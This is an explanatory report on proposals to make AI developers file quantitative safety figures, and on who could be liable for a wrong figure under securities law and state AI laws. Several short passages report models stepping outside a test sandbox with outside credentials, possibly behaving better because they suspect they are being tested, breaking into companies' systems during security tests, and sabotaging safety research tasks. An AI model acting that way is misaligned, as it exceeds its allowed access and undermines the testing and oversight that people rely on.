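# Mandatory quantitative safety metrics for AI developers and liability for what they file

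## What it would mean to make AI developers file safety figures

A quantitative safety metric is a number meant to show how dangerous an AI system is or how well its developer controls it. Examples include the rate at which a model fails a safety test and the share of an AI system's work that a person checks. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, already publish many such numbers, but they mostly decide which ones to publish, how to calculate them and when to stop. US lawmakers, companies and advocates disagree over whether the law should require specific figures on a fixed schedule, and over who should be able to hold a developer liable when a figure is wrong.

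Most of the published numbers sit in system cards, which are technical reports on how a developer built and tested a model, what limits it found and what it did about the risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs past 200 pages, and Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. A safety framework is a standing document that sets out the severe harms a developer guards against and the measures it will take to prevent them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine state, European and voluntary schemes, all of which include a duty to write such a framework and publish at least a redacted version. Firm numerical commitments are scarcer. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an expert panel graded nine companies and found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and independent audits.

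No general federal law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (September 2026). California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws. That same month, OpenAI asked Congress to impose mandatory rules, including incident reporting, on itself and its competitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Anthropic volunteered three measures of its own choosing in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

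### Kinds of safety figure

Capability scores measure what a model can do, including harmful things. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a typical example. Anthropic tested whether its models could find 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5, running without safeguards, found 81.3%. Defenders and attackers both want that skill, so the score means little for safety unless the reader also knows who can use the model and what prevents misuse.

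Failure rates measure how often a model or a safeguard does what it should not. For the same release, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment). Most of the tasks had no solution inside the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The drop may reflect a real improvement, but some of it could come from the model recognising that it was being tested, since Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was under evaluation more often than earlier Claude models did.

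Incident counts tally harmful or alarming events. CNA reported that by mid-September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Such a count rises when more incidents occur, but also when a company looks harder for them, so a developer with poor monitoring can truthfully report zero.

Process figures describe the developer's own operations. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* lists several from Anthropic's post. As of August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, and about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on its main internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those,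 or one in 2,000, went to human staff. An outsider cannot tell from that ratio whether very little was wrong or the automated reviewers missed things.

### Four choices in any mandate

A law that requires safety figures has to specify what developers measure, who receives the results, who is liable to whom for errors, and which companies must comply and when. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and a federal blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) handle these points quite differently. The main sources are National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) for SB 53 and ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) for the blueprint. Both the law and the blueprint measure the computing power used for training in floating-point operations (FLOP).

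| | SB 53, from National Law Review | Federal blueprint, from ARI |
|---|---|---|
| What developers report | A safety framework, a report on each new model, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, critical incidents | Auditable measures of automated AI research, such as its share of computing power and the share of its output that people examine |
| Who receives it | The public gets frameworks and model reports; the state's emergency office gets incidents and risk summaries | The federal government, in confidence, with public summaries in one category |
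| Who acts on errors | The state Attorney General, with penalties up to $1 million per violation; private parties cannot sue | The government, which penalises knowingly false statements and protects good-faith corrections |
| Which companies | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP; the fullest duties start above $500 million in yearly revenue | Those that train a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year |
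| When | Before a model's release; within 15 days of an incident, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; risk summaries normally every three months | Every quarter, and within four business days of a material change |

The choice of measure is partly a policy question. California leaves it largely to the companies, which design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them while public bodies check the claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call this approach "trust but verify", which is also their title. The blueprint would instead have a regulator write the measurement rules, which would need to be detailed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 model and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when each question had one right answer to pick. In a harder format,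 where a model had to pick out every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so only this format showed progress in a worrying skill. A statute that named the test but not the format would let each developer choose the format.

Who receives the figures matters because a developer will tell a regulator in confidence things it would not publish. But people outside the agency, such as customers, researchers and rivals, can challenge a figure only if it is public.

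Liability depends largely on the state of mind that a penalty requires. Under ARI's blueprint, a developer that files a false figure through carelessness, without knowing it is false, faces no penalty for the falsehood. Liability also depends on who can sue. An attorney general brings a few cases on the public's behalf, whereas shareholders who lost money have their own reasons to sue.

A mandate could cover five companies or fifty depending on its size threshold, and thresholds become outdated. ARI concedes that computing power is an imperfect proxy for capability, because better algorithms let developers match today's strongest models with less of it. It wants the regulator to review the threshold on a fixed schedule.

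### Securities law as a ready-made system

Investors are another possible audience for safety figures. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose their finances and the risks they face, and it can bring cases over false statements. The SEC does not judge whether a product is safe, so a safety figure falls under its authority only as information about an investment.

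Four SEC forms matter most here. A company files Form S-1 before its first public share offering. After that, it must file an annual report on Form 10-K, quarterly reports on Form 10-Q, and a Form 8-K soon after certain significant events. For example, it must file an 8-K within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly (*SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*, 2026). *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI disclosures to these forms. SSRC's *New Policy Note Proposes Framework for AI Governance* lists the additions as an 8-K item for AI incidents and a standing 10-K section on AI strategy, governance, risk and dependencies.

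Information is material if it is substantially likely to matter to a reasonable investor, so danger to the public counts only so far as it affects the investment. A model that deceives its testers during testing may cost its developer nothing, and CNA points out that a company may have no clear duty to disclose such a discovery when there is no data breach, investor impact or consumer harm. In December 2025, SEC chairman Paul Atkins rejected a preliminary proposal for more AI disclosure on the ground that companies must already report whatever is material, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025).

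A company can file information with the SEC or furnish it. Only filed information carries the special liability of Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act, but the general rules against fraud apply to both. Companies commonly furnish their earnings announcements. A company may also incorporate a document by reference, which makes it legally part of another document, usually one that the company uses to sell shares, and subject to that document's liability. The same incorrect failure rate could therefore expose a developer to quite different lawsuits depending on how it reached the SEC.

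### The case for a mandate and the case against

The most obvious gain is that safety results would be easier to compare across developers. Reed and colleagues looked at three model reports from spring 2025, all among the most detailed of their time. Google DeepMind's gave confidence intervals for its virology result but no human scores to compare it with, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's gave human scores but no labelled intervals. Outsiders can only partly repair this afterwards. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, puts ten models on a common scale, but 13 of the 70 underlying values are estimates and the original tests are still not equivalent.

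Developers also choose what to leave undisclosed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 AI agents it covered. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Many of the indicators had changed and new companies had been added, so the drop doesn't precisely measure how much disclosure declined. Some disclosure clearly did decline, though. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

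Developers can also disclose a safety finding without making it prominent. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian laboratory Simula, reports that UK government testers found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic's system card included the finding, but beneath a reassuring headline. A form with a fixed line for that number would have made it harder to miss.

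A mandate would also create a dated record to compare with later events. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped voluntary pledges to pause development unilaterally near their own danger limits. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products, including in figures it publishes voluntarily, but it has nothing to check if the company published nothing. Singer and colleagues see the record as useful to lawmakers too, who risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and allowing serious harm if they wait. ARI's Chris MacKenzie argues in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* that disclosure also pushes companies to "race to the top" on safety.

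The most serious objection is that the measurements are not ready. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) wrote that the severe-risk evaluations, comparable reports and third-party audits in one set of proposed duties all relied on methods that did not yet exist. A legal duty could keep a poor test in use, or make a weak number seem more reliable because it appears in an official filing.

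Developers may also game the figures they file. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting test results in a common layout, warns of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents thorough paperwork as proof of a thorough test. Process figures seem especially easy to game. For example, a company can double its human review rate by halving the time reviewers have for each item. ARI has partly anticipated this, and would pair the rate with a test of whether the volume and speed of AI output still allow real assessment.

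Cost is probably the weakest objection to a mandate that covers only companies with hundreds of millions of dollars to spend. The objection would be stronger if lawmakers lowered the thresholds or if each state required a different figure.

Disclosure can also help rival developers and people who want to cause harm. Detailed test transcripts may contain hazardous information, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes reducing this risk through redaction and restricted circulation. When the nonprofit evaluator METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still freely share its top-level conclusions about risk, which appear in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at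 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If developers had to publish figures, it would be harder to share conclusions while withholding evidence, because the figures are the evidence. Filing them confidentially with a regulator would meet much of the objection, but the public would have to trust the regulator's interpretation of figures it could not see.

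## Filed or furnished: who can sue over a wrong figure

Suppose a developer reports that its safeguards fail in 0.2% of attacks (attempts to make the model do something forbidden), when its own tests found 2%. Its shares trade on a US exchange, and the price falls when the higher figure comes out. Whether investors can recover anything depends on which document contained the wrong figure and how the error happened. For example, an engineer may have misplaced a decimal point, or an executive may have known about the 2% and published the smaller number.

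Most of the law comes from the Securities Act of 1933, which governs the sale of new shares, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which governs later trading and the reports that listed companies file. Under both, an investor has to show that the figure was false or misleading and that it was material.

The figure is easy to prove false in this example because there is only one test result. A real developer might run several sets of attacks, and 0.2% might be the accurate result on an easy set. The investor would then have to argue that the developer told a half-truth by leaving out the results on harder attacks. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that half-truths can breach Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general anti-fraud rule, but that pure silence does not breach the part of the rule that covers misstatements. A developer therefore usually faces less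 legal risk if it publishes no failure rate than if it publishes a flattering one.

### In the annual report

A 10-K is a filed document, so Section 18 of the Exchange Act applies. It covers anyone who makes a false statement of material fact in a filed document or causes someone else to make one. The investor must have bought or sold in reliance on the statement, at a price that the statement affected. Under the text reproduced in Justia's *1996 US Code* (1996), the investor does not have to prove scienter. Instead, the company has to prove that it acted in good faith and did not know the statement was false, which it could probably do if the error was a misplaced decimal point. The investor must sue within one year of discovering the facts and within three years of the claim arising, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, Commerce and Trade* (2026).

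The hard part is proving reliance. In *Heit v. Weitzen* (1968), the federal appeals court in New York held that the investor must have relied on the filed report itself, which lawyers call "eyeball" reliance. A fund could meet this standard if its analyst opened the 10-K, put the 0.2% figure into a risk model and bought shares as a result, but someone who read the figure in a news article could not.

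Rule 10b-5 also applies to the 10-K, but it requires the investor to prove scienter. *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) ruled out liability for mere negligence, though the appeals courts accept recklessness. Under *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the complaint must also set out facts that make scienter at least as plausible as any innocent explanation.

But reliance is much easier to prove. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) lets courts presume that anyone who trades in an efficient market relies on the price, and that the price reflects what the company has told the public. Thousands of shareholders can then sue together as a class even if none of them read the 10-K. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the figure had no effect on the price. Under *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the shareholders must also prove that the misstatement caused their loss, and showing that they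 paid an inflated price is not enough.

Scienter could be hard to prove against an AI developer. The people who knew about the 2% might be safety researchers who never saw a draft of the 10-K, and the executives who approved it might not have seen the test logs. Courts disagree about whether a company can have a guilty state of mind when nobody responsible for the statement had one.

The chief executive and chief financial officer are also personally exposed. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires them to certify in each 10-K and 10-Q that, to their knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of material fact, and that they have evaluated the controls that bring important information to them. Both statements cover a safety figure in the report. Section 906 requires a second certificate, with criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation. That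 certificate concerns the report's legal compliance and the company's financial condition, so it applies less clearly to a failure rate.

Investors cannot sue under either section, although they often cite the certificates as evidence. A signature does not by itself decide liability under Rule 10b-5 either. According to FindLaw's *Liability for Persons Signing SEC Disclosure Documents*, courts distinguish inside directors, who take part in daily operations, from outside directors. Section 20(a) of the Exchange Act lets investors sue people who controlled the company, unless those people acted in good faith and did not induce the violation.

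The SEC has an easier task than any investor, because it does not have to prove reliance or loss. It can charge the company over an inaccurate periodic report without proving intent. Prosecutors, by contrast, must prove that a person wilfully and knowingly made a false statement in a report that the Exchange Act requires, a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison.

### In a furnished 8-K

The developer might put the 0.2% in its quarterly earnings release, attached to a Form 8-K under Item 2.02, or in a presentation given to all investors at once under Item 7.01. Under the form's instructions, the information counts as furnished in both cases, unless the company chooses to file it or incorporates it into another document.

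An investor who read the figure in a furnished 8-K has no Section 18 claim, and the officers' certificates do not cover the figure. But Rule 10b-5 applies equally to furnished and filed figures. An earnings release often reaches the market before the 10-K, so the furnished version may be the one that moves the price and leads to a class action. The SEC can still bring a reporting charge, and the federal law against lying to government agencies also covers furnished documents.

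### In a share-offering prospectus

To sell shares to the public, a company files a registration statement, which is mostly the prospectus. If the 0.2% appears there, Section 11 of the Securities Act lets people who bought the registered shares sue over it. They do not have to prove scienter or that the figure caused their loss, and they generally have to prove reliance only if they bought after the company had published a later earnings statement covering at least 12 months. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court described the issuing company's liability as virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements. So the company could be liable here for the misplaced decimal point, which would probably not make it liable in a 10-K.

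More people can also be sued under Section 11. Bracewell's *Section 11 in Review* (2024) lists everyone who signed the registration statement, every director, every underwriter (the banks that sell the shares), and accountants, engineers and appraisers who agreed to be named as having prepared or certified part of the statement. An outside laboratory could plausibly fall into this last group if it agreed to be named as having certified the failure rate.

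Everyone except the issuing company has a due-diligence defence. For parts of the document that no expert certified, defendants must prove that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal court in New York rejected the defence for directors and underwriters who had largely taken management's word. A bank relying on the defence would probably have to look at the test records behind the 0.2% figure.

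That may be difficult in practice. Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026) reports that people close to Anthropic's November 2026 offering complained of a compressed timeline and rushed document approvals. Anthropic also told some of its 22 underwriters to put no more than four bankers on the deal. If a figure in such an offering were wrong, investors would probably cite these conditions to challenge the banks' defence.

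Section 12(a)(2) of the Securities Act adds a claim against whoever sold the shares by means of the prospectus. The buyer can return the shares and recover the price with interest. Sellers are not liable if they prove that they did not know of the error and could not have discovered it with reasonable care. *Gustafson v. Alloyd* (1995) largely confined this claim to public offerings.

In a prospectus, a measured failure rate is a statement of fact, while "We believe our safeguards are effective" is an opinion. Under *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about the basis for that opinion that a reasonable investor would expect to hear, and a 2% failure rate might well be such a fact.

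### On a website, or in a confidential report

Section 18 does not apply to figures in system cards or other reports on the developer's website, and no officer certifies them. Rule 10b-5 does apply, because it covers public statements that investors can reasonably be expected to rely on, wherever the company makes them. Shareholders of a listed company could bring much the same class action as they could over an 8-K. An unlisted developer has no efficient market for its shares, so each investor would have to prove actual reliance. The Federal Trade Commission can also act on customers' behalf without proving intent, and some state AI laws impose their own penalties.

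If the 0.2% appears only in a confidential report to a regulator, investors never see it and the share price never reflects it, so none of the claims described above would succeed. Knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime under Section 1001 of the federal criminal code, punishable by up to five years in prison. A statement is material if it could influence the agency's decision, whether or not it did. Careless errors are not crimes under this section, and reports to state offices mostly fall under state law.

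A developer that tells the regulator the truth in a confidential report faces a different danger. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026), Pao, Brien and Quinn, lawyers at the firm Cooley, warn that investors can use mandatory reports to show both falsity and scienter, as they did in the suit over Cruise's driverless cars. If a developer reported a figure to the regulator as 2% and gave it as 0.2% in a press release a month later, the report would be strong evidence of scienter, the hardest part of a Rule 10b-5 claim to prove.

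The table sets out how the same figure fares in each place.

| Where the 0.2% appears | Investors' claims | If it was an honest slip | Who else is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-K | Section 18, Rule 10b-5 | Both claims probably fail; the SEC can still act | Certifying officers, people who control the company |
| Furnished 8-K | Rule 10b-5 | The claim fails; the SEC can still act | People who control the company |
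| Offering prospectus | Sections 11 and 12(a)(2), Rule 10b-5 | The company is still liable under Section 11 | Directors, signatories, underwriters, named experts |
| Website | Rule 10b-5 | The claim fails; the Federal Trade Commission may act | People who control the company |
| Confidential report to a federal agency | None directly | No crime under Section 1001 | Whoever knowingly submitted it |

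### What an investor would recover

Suppose the developer sold shares to the public at $100 and the price has since fallen to $80. The news about the failure rate caused $5 of the fall, and a slump in technology shares caused the other $15. An investor who bought in the offering still holds the shares when she sues.

Under Section 11, her damages start at the whole fall, $100 − $80 = $20 a share. The defendants can then subtract any part of the fall that they prove had another cause. If they prove all $15, she recovers $5. If they prove only $9, she recovers $11. Under Section 12(a)(2), the seller can also subtract losses that the misstatement did not cause.

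Under Rule 10b-5, the burden is on her to prove that the figure caused the $5 fall. If her expert can trace only $3 of the fall to the figure, she recovers $3. In 1995 Congress also capped these damages at the price she paid minus the average price over the 90 days after the correction. If the shares rebounded and averaged $98 over that time, she could recover no more than $2.

The date and place of purchase also matter. An investor who paid $130 on the stock exchange could claim under Section 11 only for losses below the $100 offering price. An investor who sold at $85 before the truth emerged would normally recover nothing under Rule 10b-5, because the wrong figure was still inflating the price at the time of the sale.

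A fund with a million shares would start with a claim of $20 million under Section 11 and $5 million under Rule 10b-5, so Section 11 puts it in a stronger position in settlement talks. Nearly all such cases that survive settle for far less than the theoretical loss. Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends* (2026) puts the median Section 10(b) settlement in the first half of 2026 at $23 million, or 5.4% of plaintiffs' potential damages on a standard estimate. At that rate, a loss of $5 a share yields about 27 cents a share before lawyers' fees. Settlements tend to be larger when investors can combine Section 10(b) and Section 11 claims.

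### Why a past test result has no safe harbour

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as projections and management's plans. It protects a company against private suits if the company labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could cause a different result, or if the investor cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

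"We aim to keep safeguard failures below 0.5% next year" could qualify as a plan, but "Our safeguards failed in 0.2% of attacks in March" could not, because it describes something that has already happened. Developers might try to combine the two, for example by writing that they expect the rate to stay at 0.2%. In *In re Quality Systems* (2017), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that statements about the present are not protected just because a forecast accompanies them. A developer could also argue that a test result is really a prediction of how the model will behave in use. But its warning would still omit the 2%, a known bad result, and so would be unlikely to count as meaningful.

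The safe harbour also excludes initial public offerings and companies that have not yet begun reporting to the SEC. A developer therefore lacks it when it makes its first full disclosure to investors and faces liability under Section 11. Judges have developed a similar doctrine, "bespeaks caution", which can protect forecasts in a first offering but, like the safe harbour, does not protect statements of past fact. If lawmakers wanted to protect uncertain safety measurements, they would have to write a specific provision, as the SEC did for some climate figures.

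### How much difference filing makes

The evidence suggests that moving a figure from a furnished document to a filed one does not greatly increase a company's liability under Section 18, contrary to a common assumption. In *Lesser-Known Securities Law Theories and D&O Risk*, Newell, a former securities litigator at an insurance broker that covers directors and officers, calls Section 18 settlements "exceedingly rare in our experience." He attributes this to the reliance requirement, since no class could prove that each member read the filing.

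NERA's *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* (2026) finds that 112 of the 118 federal class actions in the first half of 2026 alleged violations of Rule 10b-5, Section 11 or Section 12. Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends in 2025* (2026) reports 207 class actions under these provisions in 2025, 176 of them based on Section 10(b) alone.

These figures probably understate the use of Section 18, because funds that rely on it usually sue outside class actions. Mintz's *Five Advantages to Section 18* (2015) recommended it to institutions, although it noted that some courts require facts that strongly suggest negligence. National Law Review's *Section 18 "Eyeball Reliance" Claim Brought to the SPAC Fight* (2022) describes a suit over the energy company Alta Mesa in which investors added a Section 18 claim to others, including one under Section 10(b). Section 18 seems most useful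 to a large fund that kept records of what its analysts read but cannot prove that anyone lied.

Incorporation by reference probably matters more. After a year or so of timely reporting, a listed company can usually register new shares on Form S-3, a short form that incorporates the latest 10-K and any reports the company files while the offering continues. Form S-8, which covers shares for employees, works in much the same way. The 0.2% in a 10-K then becomes part of a registration statement, and anyone who bought those shares can sue over it under Section 11 without proving scienter or having read the filing. Directors and underwriters must be able to defend a figure they may never have checked. A furnished 8-K stays out of the registration statement unless the company incorporates it.

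Even so, Section 11 is harder to use against established companies. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that investors must trace their shares to the faulty registration statement. This is often possible after a first offering, when the only shares on the market came from it. Once new shares mix with millions of older ones, few investors can do it except those who bought directly in the offering. A developer that is not selling shares also has no Section 11 exposure from a new 10-K. Filing therefore adds a lot of liability for companies that often raise money from the public, but little for others.

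Recent AI cases do not show how much Section 11 will matter for developers. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts 15 AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026. All included Section 10(b) claims, and only one also included a Section 11 claim. But Cooley notes that suits over initial public offerings typically arrive about 300 days after the offering. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, listed in June 2026 and Anthropic listed in November, so any suits over what they told investors may well come in 2027.

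If the SEC required companies to report the failure rate in registration statements, investors could also sue those that left it out, because Section 11 covers omissions of required facts as well as false statements.

### Does heavier liability make figures more accurate?

The case for heavier liability is that it makes people check the figures. Directors who may have to prove they made a reasonable investigation have a reason to ask how the testers counted failures, and officers who certify the company's controls have a reason to make sure the safety team's results reach the finance team.

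Private suits also returned far more money to investors in 2024 than SEC enforcement did, with $3.7 billion from class settlements compared with $345 million, according to Labaton's *SpaceX’s IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize*. Labaton represents investors in these suits, so it has an interest in the comparison. Alston & Bird (2026), writing for companies, warns them not to treat a less active SEC as a sign of lower litigation risk.

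Part of the deterrent effect is doubtful, though. Grundfest (2013), in *Damages and Reliance Under Section 10(b) of the Exchange Act*, sets out a long-standing objection to class actions over ordinary trading. For every investor who bought at an inflated price, another innocent investor sold at that price and gained as much. The company or its insurer then pays the settlement, so current shareholders bear much of the cost, and executives very rarely pay anything. Grundfest acknowledges that other scholars make a credible case that private suits deter fraud and compensate people whom the SEC would not help. The objection has less force under Section 11 when the company sold the shares, because it received the inflated price.

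Critics also say that liability produces guarded or empty disclosure, and lawyers' advice supports them. Pao and colleagues recommend plain, nontechnical language in public statements, because courts are less likely to measure it against a legal or industry definition. They add that courts often treat general statements about safety as puffery, meaning talk too vague for an investor to rely on. Under *Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021), a company can also point to the generic nature of a statement as evidence that it did not affect the share price. A developer that publishes voluntarily therefore takes much less legal risk by claiming "robust safeguards" than by reporting a figure such as 0.2%.

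A rule requiring the number would leave developers less room for vagueness, but they could still choose an easier set of attacks, report a very wide range, or test less. A company that never ran the harder test has no record of a 2% result, which makes scienter difficult to prove under Rule 10b-5 and good faith easier to prove under Section 18.

Liability could also discourage corrections. *A Rising Threat*, a paper from the Institute for Legal Reform, a business lobby, quotes Congress's 1995 finding that securities suits often rested on nothing more than "a company's announcement of bad news". A developer that found its own error and corrected a figure from 0.2% to 2% would be making that kind of announcement.

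Strict liability seems a poor match for a measurement that two competent teams could calculate differently. It makes more sense once a rule specifies the attack set, the definition of failure and the date, because an error is then much closer to an accounting mistake.

### Arbitration clauses

All these private claims depend on investors being able to sue together at a reasonable cost. The SEC made that less certain on 19 September 2025, when it announced in *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements of Issuers* (2025) that a clause sending shareholders' claims to private arbitration would no longer affect whether it lets a company's registration statement take effect early. For decades it had discouraged companies from going public with such clauses. The SEC based the change on its view that the securities statutes do not override the Federal Arbitration Act. It declined to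 say whether any particular clause is enforceable, and it accepted that these clauses could reduce or eliminate some investors' financial incentive to sue.

The policy doesn't change the elements of any claim. It matters because these clauses usually forbid class actions. In the example, someone with 100 shares has a Rule 10b-5 claim worth $500, and no lawyer would take it as an individual case.

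In October 2026, National Law Review's *SpaceX’s Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications* reported that the law professor Mohsen Manesh knew of only two listed companies with such clauses, the oil explorer Zion Oil & Gas and SpaceX, both Texas corporations.

Delaware, where many large companies incorporate, amended its law in August 2025, and most lawyers read the change as a ban on mandatory arbitration clauses. *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) argues that the text never mentions arbitration. *Rebuttal to “Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses”* (Manesh, 2026) replies that the legislature's summary does mention it, and requires that shareholders keep access to a Delaware court. Manesh's argument is stronger, but he concedes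 that the Federal Arbitration Act might still override the state's rule.

SpaceX's bylaws would split the claims over our false figure. Section 11 claims go to the Texas Business Court, while Exchange Act claims, which federal but not state courts can hear, go to arbitration, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026). Investors must bring their claims individually in both places, including claims against the underwriters. The arbitration rules otherwise closely follow federal litigation, including its pleading standards and full review for legal error.

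Supreme Court precedent strongly supports SpaceX's ban on class actions where arbitration applies. In the Texas court, the ban must be valid under ordinary contract law and the securities statutes' rules against waiving investors' rights. No court had ruled on it by October 2026, but investors may soon have reason to challenge it because SpaceX's shares fell below their $135 offering price in July.

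Other companies may not adopt arbitration clauses even if SpaceX wins. Berger and Matera point out in *The SEC Opened the Door to Mandatory Shareholder Arbitration* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that one class settlement ends all the claims, while a company with an arbitration clause might face thousands of separate proceedings. Many large institutional investors also oppose the clauses.

If courts do uphold the clauses, small shareholders will lose the most. A fund with a million shares and a $5 million loss could still afford to arbitrate, and Section 18 would work about as well for it as before, since Section 18 claims were never well suited to class actions. The clauses do not bind the SEC or prosecutors.

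## What AI developers must already report under state and EU law

Securities law makes a developer liable for a wrong safety figure but seldom requires it to publish one. California, New York, Illinois, Connecticut and the European Union have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, and most of these laws require regular reporting, nearly all of it descriptive. None of them requires a developer to publish a particular safety figure, so a reader comparing two developers' reports would mostly be comparing descriptions.

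### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies once a developer starts training a general-purpose model whose training will take more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

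A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework covers ten topics, including how the company sets the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it uses outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The company must review its framework yearly and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

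The thresholds don't have to be numbers. A developer could probably comply by writing "able to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon" without naming a test or a score.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must list the model's languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, and the only figure it must contain is the release date. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A statement such as "Testing did not show that the model reached our threshold" might be enough to meet the requirement to report results. The leading developers' system cards voluntarily go far beyond these requirements, and a company could cut a 200-page card to ten pages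 without obviously breaking the law.

Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests. It sets no format for them, and how much they contain depends on how often the company assesses itself.

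Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk, but the definition of such an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control count only if they result in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-ins at three companies that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 would therefore probably not have been reportable unless Claude had also deceived Anthropic in this way.

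From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report may include California's first official count of these incidents, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers will not be able to tell which developer reported what.

### False statements and penalties in California

SB 53's ban on false statements is its most important provision for the figures that developers publish voluntarily. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make one about its compliance with its own framework. The ban extends beyond official reports, so it could cover a blog post or an interview.

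SB 53 excuses a false statement only if the developer honestly believed it and had reasonable grounds for making it. Suppose the developer in the earlier example published a failure rate of 0.2% instead of 2% because an engineer misplaced a decimal point. The developer could easily show good faith, so the case would depend on whether it was reasonable to publish the figure without checking it. Rule 10b-5 would not cover that mistake. But SB 53 is narrower in subject matter. Its ban would cover a false failure rate for safeguards against bioweapons, but probably not one for safeguards against ordinary consumer fraud.

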